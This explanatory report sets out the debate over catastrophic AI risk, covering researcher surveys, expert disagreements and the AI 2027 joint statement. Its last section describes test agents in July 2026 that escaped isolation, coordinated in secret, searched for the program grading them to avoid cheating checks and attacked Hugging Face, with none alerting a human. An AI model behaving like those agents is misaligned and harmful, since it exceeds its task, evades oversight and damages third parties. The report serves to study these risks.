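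On misaligned goals, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally and ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its owners would scrap it long before anyone let it run a factory. The safety community replies that a deceptive system would behave well during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call it an engineering problem. They say developers can examine a model's inner workings, use other AI systems to catch deception, and keep limits in place that do not depend on the model's honesty. The two sides therefore disagree about whether detection methods will improve as fast as models' ability to deceive, which is a narrower question than whether AI will kill everyone.

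Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because they think research could show that the true risk is zero. They think it may resemble the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and astronomers found out by taking more measurements. Nuclear war is different because no measurement now could settle whether it will happen. The comparison is a good argument for research, which they support, but a poor one for waiting, because astronomers can measure an orbit years before an impact, whereas conclusive evidence about AI takeover might come only when one happens.

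### Resilience or restrictions

Narayanan and Kapoor, like Christiano, regard any probability of an AI catastrophe as a personal judgement. They think governments should not use such estimates to justify restricting what people may build, since reasonable people can reject them. They prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks whose source nobody can predict. For example, email filters catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them, whereas a model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a thief.

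In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose requiring licences to build powerful models, controlling exports and banning open models, policies they call nonproliferation. They argue that enforcement would have to become ever stricter, because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling. They also argue that if everyone relied on a few approved models, one flaw could affect all of them at once, much as worms could spread widely when most computers ran Windows. A reviewer for Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss recent work, pointed out that this reasoning does not count against laws on the harms of existing systems, such as deepfakes.

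Most of their recommendations would help whichever side is right. These include research on risks, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They admit that promoting open models is an exception, because it would make a superintelligence harder to control if one turned out to be possible. They would still promote open models, but cautiously, and be ready to change course. Changing course would affect only future models, because governments could not recall those that people had already downloaded.

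In autumn 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay in AI as Normal Technology on whether the safety movement should be a broad coalition or a narrow one. They granted that the movement was right about something important, which is that societies spend far too little on preventing disasters. In 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and put the cost of preparing at $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, but governments never carried out most of those recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in an even worse state. They found Dario Amodei's warning that swarms of agents might take over the entire internet somewhat exaggerated but worth studying.

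They still rejected longtermism and the case for existential risk. They think the people warning about it are sincere but wrong, and that the warnings make AI less safe. A broad coalition would have room for engineers like them, who want protection against engineered pathogens and cyberattacks but don't believe machines will take over.

The essay also exposes a weakness in its own plan. Resilience needs thousands of hospitals, banks and water companies to spend money before anything has gone wrong, and the history of pandemic preparation suggests that they won't. Restricting frontier models would involve only a handful of companies. But resilience is still useful when only some organisations invest in it, because each hospital that secures its computers is safer even if its neighbour does nothing. A ban on dangerous models might achieve very little if one capable country ignored it.

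### How accelerationists differ

Accelerationists oppose most restraint on AI, and so go much further than LeCun or Princeton's Narayanan and Kapoor. Effective accelerationists, as Texas Public Radio describes them, expect AI to cure diseases and raise living standards, so they regard delay as the real harm. The overlapping "tech right" also argues that regulation would let China overtake the United States. Its best-known figures are investors and executives, such as Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, a former White House adviser who accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, Fortune (2026) reports. Andreessen, his fellow investor Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded a political fund, Leading the Future, to campaign against candidates who favour regulation. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of the industry's chips, has called predictions of an AI apocalypse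 "complete nonsense" and wants only light regulation. LeCun also complains of regulatory capture, but he accepts safety standards for products. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to act wherever the market fails to make companies careful, and they reject the idea that countries must choose between regulation and innovation.

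## What surveys show about how many hold each view

A team at University College London asked AI researchers what one thing most worried them about AI, and 3.4 per cent named existential risk. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked AI researchers for probabilities instead. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Both results can be right, because someone can think a catastrophe fairly likely and still worry more about something else.

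*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the London results, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports AI Impacts' results. Two earlier surveys show that many researchers already had worries about AI before ChatGPT made them public. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, two-thirds of whom wanted safety research to have more priority. In the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey of people who work on natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, over a third of respondents thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war.

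Several newer surveys are much smaller. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll by the news site Cybernews, and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports one by the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania gives figures from a December 2024 survey, a date that matches AI Impacts' fourth survey. There is also a poll of leading figures in the safety community, and a Delphi study, in which experts can revise their answers after seeing the group's.

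| Survey | Who answered (response rate) | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, autumn 2019 | 524 machine-learning authors (17%) | How much priority should AI safety research have, compared with now? | 68% said more |
| NLP Community Metasurvey, May–June 2022 | 327 language researchers (about 5%) | Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century? | 36% agreed |
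| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading venues (15%) | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Median 5% or 10%, depending on the version |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers (7.6%, counting everyone who started) | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
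| Survey in Hanania, December 2024 | AI researchers | How likely is extinction or extreme disempowerment? | Median 10% |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 experts | Which risks concern you most? | No single concern above 27% |
| Poll of safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 people | How likely is extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100? | Median 25% |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | How plausible is it that self-improving AI becomes a major risk to humanity within five years? | 30% very plausible, 33% somewhat |
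| Svenska Dagbladet, late 2026 | 50 Nordic researchers and experts | How likely is AI to cause extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050? | From low to 60–80%; some thought nobody could estimate it |

### Probabilities of extinction

Grace and colleagues wrote to every author they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered each of them $50. To keep the survey short, they gave people random selections of the questions. Everyone who finished got one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

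- How likely are future AI advances to cause it? The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2.
- How likely are they to cause it within the next 100 years? The median was 5 per cent and the mean 14.4.
- How likely is human inability to control advanced AI to cause it? The median was 10 per cent and the mean 19.4.

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers. Between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the version, said 10 per cent or more.

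The 38 per cent comes from another question, which asked people to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100 per cent among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. Sixty-eight per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still put at least 5 per cent on extremely bad outcomes. Among people who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 per cent put at least 5 per cent on extremely good ones.

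The answers to the three versions of the extinction question are not quite consistent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined, yet people asked about it gave higher estimates. Each version went to a different random group, so no one contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may have raised the estimates by making the catastrophe easier to imagine.

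The median rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in December 2024, but one version of the question had already produced 10 per cent in 2023, which is a reason not to make much of a difference between 5 and 10 per cent. Hanania puts the 25th and 75th percentiles of the December 2024 answers at 1 and 25 per cent, a spread similar to the one Grace and colleagues found, and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". The Nordic poll two years later also suggests wide disagreement. Its most pessimistic answers came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, while other respondents called the evidence for a catastrophe very weak.

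Respondents to the 2023 survey also doubted a premise of the argument for loss of control. Grace and colleagues asked how likely at least some leading AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. Respondents rated "take actions to attain power" least likely, and it was the only trait the median respondent thought less likely than not. But 82 per cent expected such systems to find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Advocates of instrumental convergence would reply that gaining power is one of those ways.

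### The one greatest worry

O'Donovan and colleagues invited about 99,500 researchers who had recently published AI papers to describe their greatest worry in their own words. They received 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, placing each answer in up to three. The most common were malicious use (10.6 per cent), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 per cent).

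The 3.4 per cent for existential risk leaves out people with similar worries. O'Donovan and colleagues put 4.0 per cent of answers under "alignment and control", 2.0 per cent under "advanced AI" and 1.0 per cent under "disempowerment". Together with existential risk, these cover at most about 10 per cent of answers, because one answer could fall into several of the four categories. The percentages for all the categories add up to about 137, so such overlaps were common. Some of the answers were also not about catastrophe. The team's example for alignment and control was a worry about using AI for "increasingly high-stakes decisions" without knowing whether it served people's interests, which a fairness researcher might share.

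The 10 per cent limit covers worries about AI escaping control, but not every catastrophic risk. The malicious use category covered both criminals who clone voices and terrorists who design pathogens, so the published figures don't show how many of those respondents had mass deaths in mind.

The London survey gives little support to the ethics community's priorities either. Only 4.5 per cent of answers mentioned bias, barely more than the share that mentioned existential risk. Privacy got 4.0 per cent and inequality 3.8 per cent. Hype (5.1 per cent) and the public's misunderstanding of AI (5.4 per cent) each came up more often than any of these. When the team offered people a list, however, they did choose present harms. Disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime came top, and the British public had picked the same three in a 2023 survey.

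### How 3 per cent and 38 to 51 per cent can both be true

A researcher might put the chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity at 10 per cent and also be certain that fake videos are already misleading voters. If asked for her single greatest worry, she may well write "fake videos". The London team would then file her answer under misinformation, while AI Impacts would count her among those who gave at least a 10 per cent chance of disaster.

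If the two samples held similar opinions, many researchers who give extinction-level outcomes a sizeable chance must still worry most about something else. At least 38 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents put that chance at 10 per cent or more, but at most about 10 per cent of the London answers named loss of control or something close to it. So at least about three-quarters of the AI Impacts group (28 of the 38 per cent) would have named a different greatest worry. This figure is rough because the samples came from different lists eight months apart.

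The combination looks odd to anyone who ranks dangers by expected deaths, as some advocates of putting catastrophe first do, because a 10 per cent chance of extinction would outweigh any plausible harm from misinformation. Perhaps most researchers don't rank dangers this way, and worry more about visible harms than about larger, hypothetical ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspected in 2020 that this tension between how certain a harm is and how extreme it is lay behind much of the dispute.

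The probabilities may also not mean much. AI Impacts required a number even from researchers who had never thought about extinction, whereas the London question left respondents to raise the subject themselves. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, reports that people who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5 per cent, the same as everyone else. She cites this as evidence that people already worried about AI did not inflate the result. It could equally suggest that people write 5 per cent when they have no real estimate. But respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, so the concern doesn't seem to disappear with more thought.

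The wording also allowed for outcomes in which people survive. Grace concedes it is unclear how much of the probability was for literal extinction, and says AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about other things. Definitions vary even more between surveys. In the Delphi study, an event could count as "catastrophic" if it caused a loss of $100 billion. A severe cyberattack might do that without killing anyone, so an expert who expects such a catastrophe isn't necessarily predicting anything like extinction.

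Another survey suggests that mixed feelings are common among researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, in which 41 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 per cent of the public. In O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey, 87 per cent of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the British public.

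### Support for the main positions

None of these surveys included a choice between auditing hiring software and studying whether people could control advanced AI. Grace and colleagues came closest when they summarised Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and asked respondents about this problem, known as alignment. Fifty-four per cent called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

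Seventy per cent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up only slightly from 2022. Grace and colleagues defined safety research broadly, as any work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, so the result is only limited evidence of support for the safety community in particular. Their examples included work on long-term existential risk, making models easier to interpret, and policy research on spreading AI's benefits. Some respondents saw a version that also listed measuring and reducing bias, but their answers did not differ significantly. The definition would cover both the hiring audit and the research on control.

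The same survey asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The figures are for people who answered "substantial" or "extreme":

| Scenario | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AI spreads false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| People use AI to manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
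| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

Large majorities of respondents were alarmed by fake content and by engineered viruses, which the two camps usually treat as rival priorities. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of this concern reflects how bad a scenario would be and how much reflects how likely it was.

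Survey respondents were fairly evenly divided in 2023 over how fast AI should develop. Asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, about 35 per cent chose a slower pace, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. Only 5 per cent chose "much slower", the answer closest to Eliezer Yudkowsky's position, while 16 per cent chose "much faster", the closest to accelerationism.

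Opinion may have changed since then. Playtech reports that nearly 40 per cent of the researchers in the Cybernews poll wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Both questions were about the most capable systems, whereas AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general. The Cybernews poll sampled only 103 people, so a change from 35 to 40 per cent could easily be chance.

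Yann LeCun's doubts about language models are more widely shared than his public isolation might suggest. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76 per cent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. In October 2026, 52 per cent of Cybernews's respondents still thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, although 22 per cent believed it already existed. Most of the London respondents also agreed with LeCun that advanced models should be open source, and most thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define "open source", and many supporters of open models may not have been thinking about engineered pathogens.

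O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, but a list of researchers' greatest worries cannot show that they share Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast. Respondents wrote much more about how others might use AI than about machines acting on their own, though 51 per cent also agreed that AGI was inevitable. The team didn't define AGI, and believing that it is inevitable is compatible with expecting slow and manageable change.

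### Which groups worry more

Researchers' worries differ more clearly by whether they think AGI is inevitable than by where they work. In the London survey, only 5 per cent of people who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not. The first group also named privacy, a present harm, more often (5 per cent against 2) and hype less often (2 per cent against 10). Severin Field's survey of 111 experts suggests that familiarity with the safety community's arguments may also matter.

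In the London survey, 8 per cent of women named bias, compared with 4 per cent of men. In AI Impacts' survey, women expected less extreme outcomes than men, whether good or bad. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level machines 11 years sooner than everyone else, and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

Differences between industry and universities were small. London respondents who worked for companies worried more than those in universities about hype (7 per cent to 4) and jobs (9 per cent to 7), and almost none mentioned the environment. They were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI, but 43 per cent wanted AI companies to get explicit permission before training on people's text or images, close to the 47 per cent in universities. In the AI Impacts survey, the median extinction figure was at least 5 per cent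 in both industry and academia.

The safety community is far more pessimistic than researchers in general. The 59 leaders and thinkers whose answers appear in the February 2026 poll gave a median probability of 25 per cent, and a mean of 34 per cent, for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The poll cannot show whether they are more pessimistic because their careers have given them a better understanding of the danger or because they already believed in it when they chose those careers.

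Survey results can depend heavily on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard event that adapted one of AI Impacts' extinction questions. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with AI Impacts' 5 per cent. Changes to the wording and more than two years of progress in AI may explain some of the gap, but people who spend an evening hearing about existential risk are unlikely to be typical.

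### Disputes over methods

AI Impacts has attracted more criticism than the London team, partly because newspapers reported its survey as showing a 5 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected the main objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to questions based on the assumption that human-level machines would exist. His second objection applies to the 38 per cent figure but not to the three questions about extinction, which contained no such assumption and produced slightly higher figures.

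Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without saying how extinction would happen, and that such vague ideas draw attention away from urgent problems. This is a version of the distraction claim, which other researchers have tested in experiments on the public. Grace told the magazine that it was worth having at least one survey on whether AI researchers believed in existential risk. In the FAQ, she adds that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before seeing any mention of extinction.

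Her reply addresses the suspicion that respondents encountered only talk of extinction, but it does not make their numbers reliable. Grace and colleagues' own results show how much wording matters. They asked some people when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The two events are nearly the same, but the aggregate forecasts were 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second. In a separate study they cite, college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk almost a million times lower when researchers first showed them the odds of rare events such as dying from a lightning strike.

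Grace doubts that AI researchers would be so easy to sway. She points out that anyone who meant 0.0001 per cent would have typed 0 or 1, not 5. This is a reasonable response to the idea that people entered the wrong number, but a weaker one to the possibility that they had no firm estimate and let the question influence their answer.

Researchers' forecasting record is not encouraging either. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to need about 27 years to solve long-standing mathematics problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems. By September 2026 people were already using AI to solve problems that had been open for decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Those may have been easier than the prize problems, but the forecast still looks too slow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns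 that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential, which would instead bias forecasts toward faster progress. An error in forecasting what AI can do is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, but it suggests treating both kinds of forecast as rough guesses.

Critics have also asked who paid for the survey. AI Impacts has received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, and some of its backers have supported campaigns about existential risk. The journalist Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Scientific American that people in AI were uncomfortable with the movement's influence on the agenda. Grace replies that funding for this work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to make the sample less biased. Her team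 registered its analysis in advance and published the questions, so critics can judge the wording. O'Donovan and colleagues also have commitments, since they describe the 3 per cent as a corrective to the safety community's focus on speculative risks. They could have grouped "alignment and control" with existential risk.

Self-selection is harder to rule out. Margaret Mitchell, who ignored her invitation, suggested that busy senior researchers would do the same, while people keen to be heard would answer. Grace says the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent finished the survey. Only 10 per cent said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could have come from the safety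 community. A few people probably refused because they disapproved. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their reasons in 2024, 12 replied, and two mentioned concerns about what such research leads to.

These answers make it unlikely that the safety community alone produced the 5 per cent median. They do not address Mitchell's other objection, which was about who was invited. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six technical venues and left out FAccT and the AI, Ethics, and Society conference, where many fairness researchers publish. Including those researchers might lower the figures for extinction, but they are a small part of the field, so the median might hardly change.

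Grace has criticised the London survey in turn. In the FAQ, AI Impacts puts the London survey's response rate at 4 per cent, while O'Donovan and colleagues put it at 7.6 per cent. The higher figure is based on the 7,595 people who started the survey, and the lower one on the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed. About 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted took its own survey, so the lower figure is the fairer comparison. The London team offered no payment, and Grace says it doesn't appear to have reported any attempt to measure how non-respondents differed. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

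### Engineers in industry

The large surveys found their respondents through published papers, so they missed engineers who don't publish. These may include people who maintain a bank's fraud detector or train models at a company that keeps its methods secret. In the London survey, 77 per cent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the other 23 per cent included both government staff and people in industry. O'Donovan and colleagues expect researchers in industry to become harder to reach as more AI research moves into companies with reasons for secrecy.

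Claims about what people inside the leading companies believe rest mostly on statements by individuals. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said that AI's own developers sincerely thought it could wipe out humanity before the decade was over. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, also wrote "we" when describing the belief that AI could kill everyone. Both know their colleagues far better than outsiders do, but Hubinger works on safety, and neither man gave a count. An anonymous survey of a few hundred staff at the main laboratories would be better evidence.

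Researchers compared recorded incidents with the risks that developers list in the documents they publish with their models. Malicious use made up 4 per cent of the listed risks and 22 per cent of the incidents. Developers may regard crime as the user's responsibility, or they may be describing the technical faults they know how to test for. The gap does not show that they are unconcerned about misuse, which was the most common worry among the researchers in London's survey.

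## Whether AI systems could escape human control, and what counts as evidence

People usually put catastrophic risks first if they think AI systems could escape human control, and usually don't otherwise. Experts can study the same models and still disagree about whether such an escape is possible. Researchers have looked for the reasons in a survey, an eight-week argument and a two-day workshop. Events in July 2026 provided evidence that was missing from all three.

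### Tool or agent

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked people who build or study AI how far they agreed with nine statements about it. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 per cent) replied. Roughly two-thirds of those who replied were academics and 16 per cent worked in industry.

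The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own tended to think catastrophic risks are overstated and we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People who expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The table shows average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

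| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
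| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than their colleagues to expect self-preservation drives. The two groups differed far more over whether people could simply switch off a badly behaved system. Judging from Field's published percentages, though, these averages come from only about eight safety researchers and 14 people in industry, so one or two unusual answers could shift either group's average.

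The clusters also overlap. Across the whole sample, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both.

Many respondents barely knew the safety community's vocabulary. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the term, and only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Respondents who were more familiar with such concepts tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (supervision with limited human attention), 15 per cent thought we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41 per cent of everyone else. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing this research than from rejecting its premises.

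Selection could produce the same pattern. People who already worry about AI have a reason to learn the terms, while people who find the argument silly at first will probably not read further. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey. In any case, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. A sceptic could even attribute concern about AI to a lack of knowledge, because the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning.

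Field also ran an experiment that could have helped distinguish between the two explanations. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random: Stuart Russell on alignment, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little to rule out chance, and the four passages had similar effects. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The result doesn't support Field's explanation, but a few minutes of reading is a weak test of it.

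### Eighty hours of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes 11 sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and 11 concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had suggested the concerned experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and arguing, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

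The sceptics and the concerned group hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. For at least some participants, the sceptics had little to do with that fall. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of the attention politicians and the public had paid to AI risk since GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

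The project counted only extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or almost no world economy, for at least a million years. It would not have counted an outcome in which many people survived but permanently lost control of their future. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, commented that he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

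The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers should bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink a typical gap by roughly 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

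That figure averages over both possible answers, which hides how much a surprising one could change someone's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who starts at 1 per cent and thinks some event has a one-in-five chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate rises to 3.4 per cent, and if it doesn't, her estimate falls to 0.4 per cent. The event would more than triple her estimate but still leave it far below 25 per cent.

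Much of the disagreement was about speed. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important work. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40. But the median concerned participant expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

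The two sides also began from different examples. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought of the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. More discussion would probably not settle which comparison fits AI better. The participants also came from opposite ends of the debate, so people nearer the middle might be easier to persuade.

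### A joint statement by opponents

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in the same month as "AI as Normal Technology", describes AI automating AI research and then rapidly becoming superhuman. In November 2025, three of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, published a joint statement with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The statement grew out of a workshop that July, where participants from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

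Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* sets out what its five writers agree on. They say that nobody has solved alignment and that, on the current path, AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. They therefore think people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and keep today's AI from autonomously controlling data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. They also want independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers, and agree that very rapid progress inside a company would be dangerous if it happened in secret.

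They still disagree about strong AGI, which they define as systems that can do virtually everything people do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build such a system in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from slow experience in the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They accept that their view will have failed if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade.

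The other dispute is whether the external limits that Narayanan and Kapoor favour could control such a system. Their opponents think these limits will work on weaker systems but fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side argues against six claims, including the claim that control is enough without alignment.

According to the statement, both sides also thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, so a record score, though a popular kind of evidence, cannot show which of them is right. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such scores are a good guide to how easily AI could do the corresponding jobs. How a system behaves when it has room to misbehave is better evidence about control than its benchmark scores.

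### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It gave tasks to tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that can use software tools and work for long periods without supervision. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

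Many of the tasks appear to have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed when they found a way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents ran their own programs on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

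METR's investigators inferred the agents' motives from the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 were looking for information about the program that marked the test. These agents expected the program to check their records for cheating. OpenAI had not set up that check, so agents that had already worked out the answer could have passed by submitting it.

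Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One justified carrying on by writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to join and another that vetoed a plan to email a stranger because it would be manipulative. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found at most six, none of which alerted one.

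People at OpenAI had several chances to step in. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but staff on duty advised that the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity knocked a shared internal service offline, and OpenAI discovered that the agents had taken control of it. The company made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents got out again the next day.

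Hugging Face shut the intruders out on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. It had asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them while dealing with the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anadolu Agency's "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (July 2026) reported that Anthropic's cases went back to April and that the company had set up the tests wrongly.

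### Loss of control, bad security or negligence

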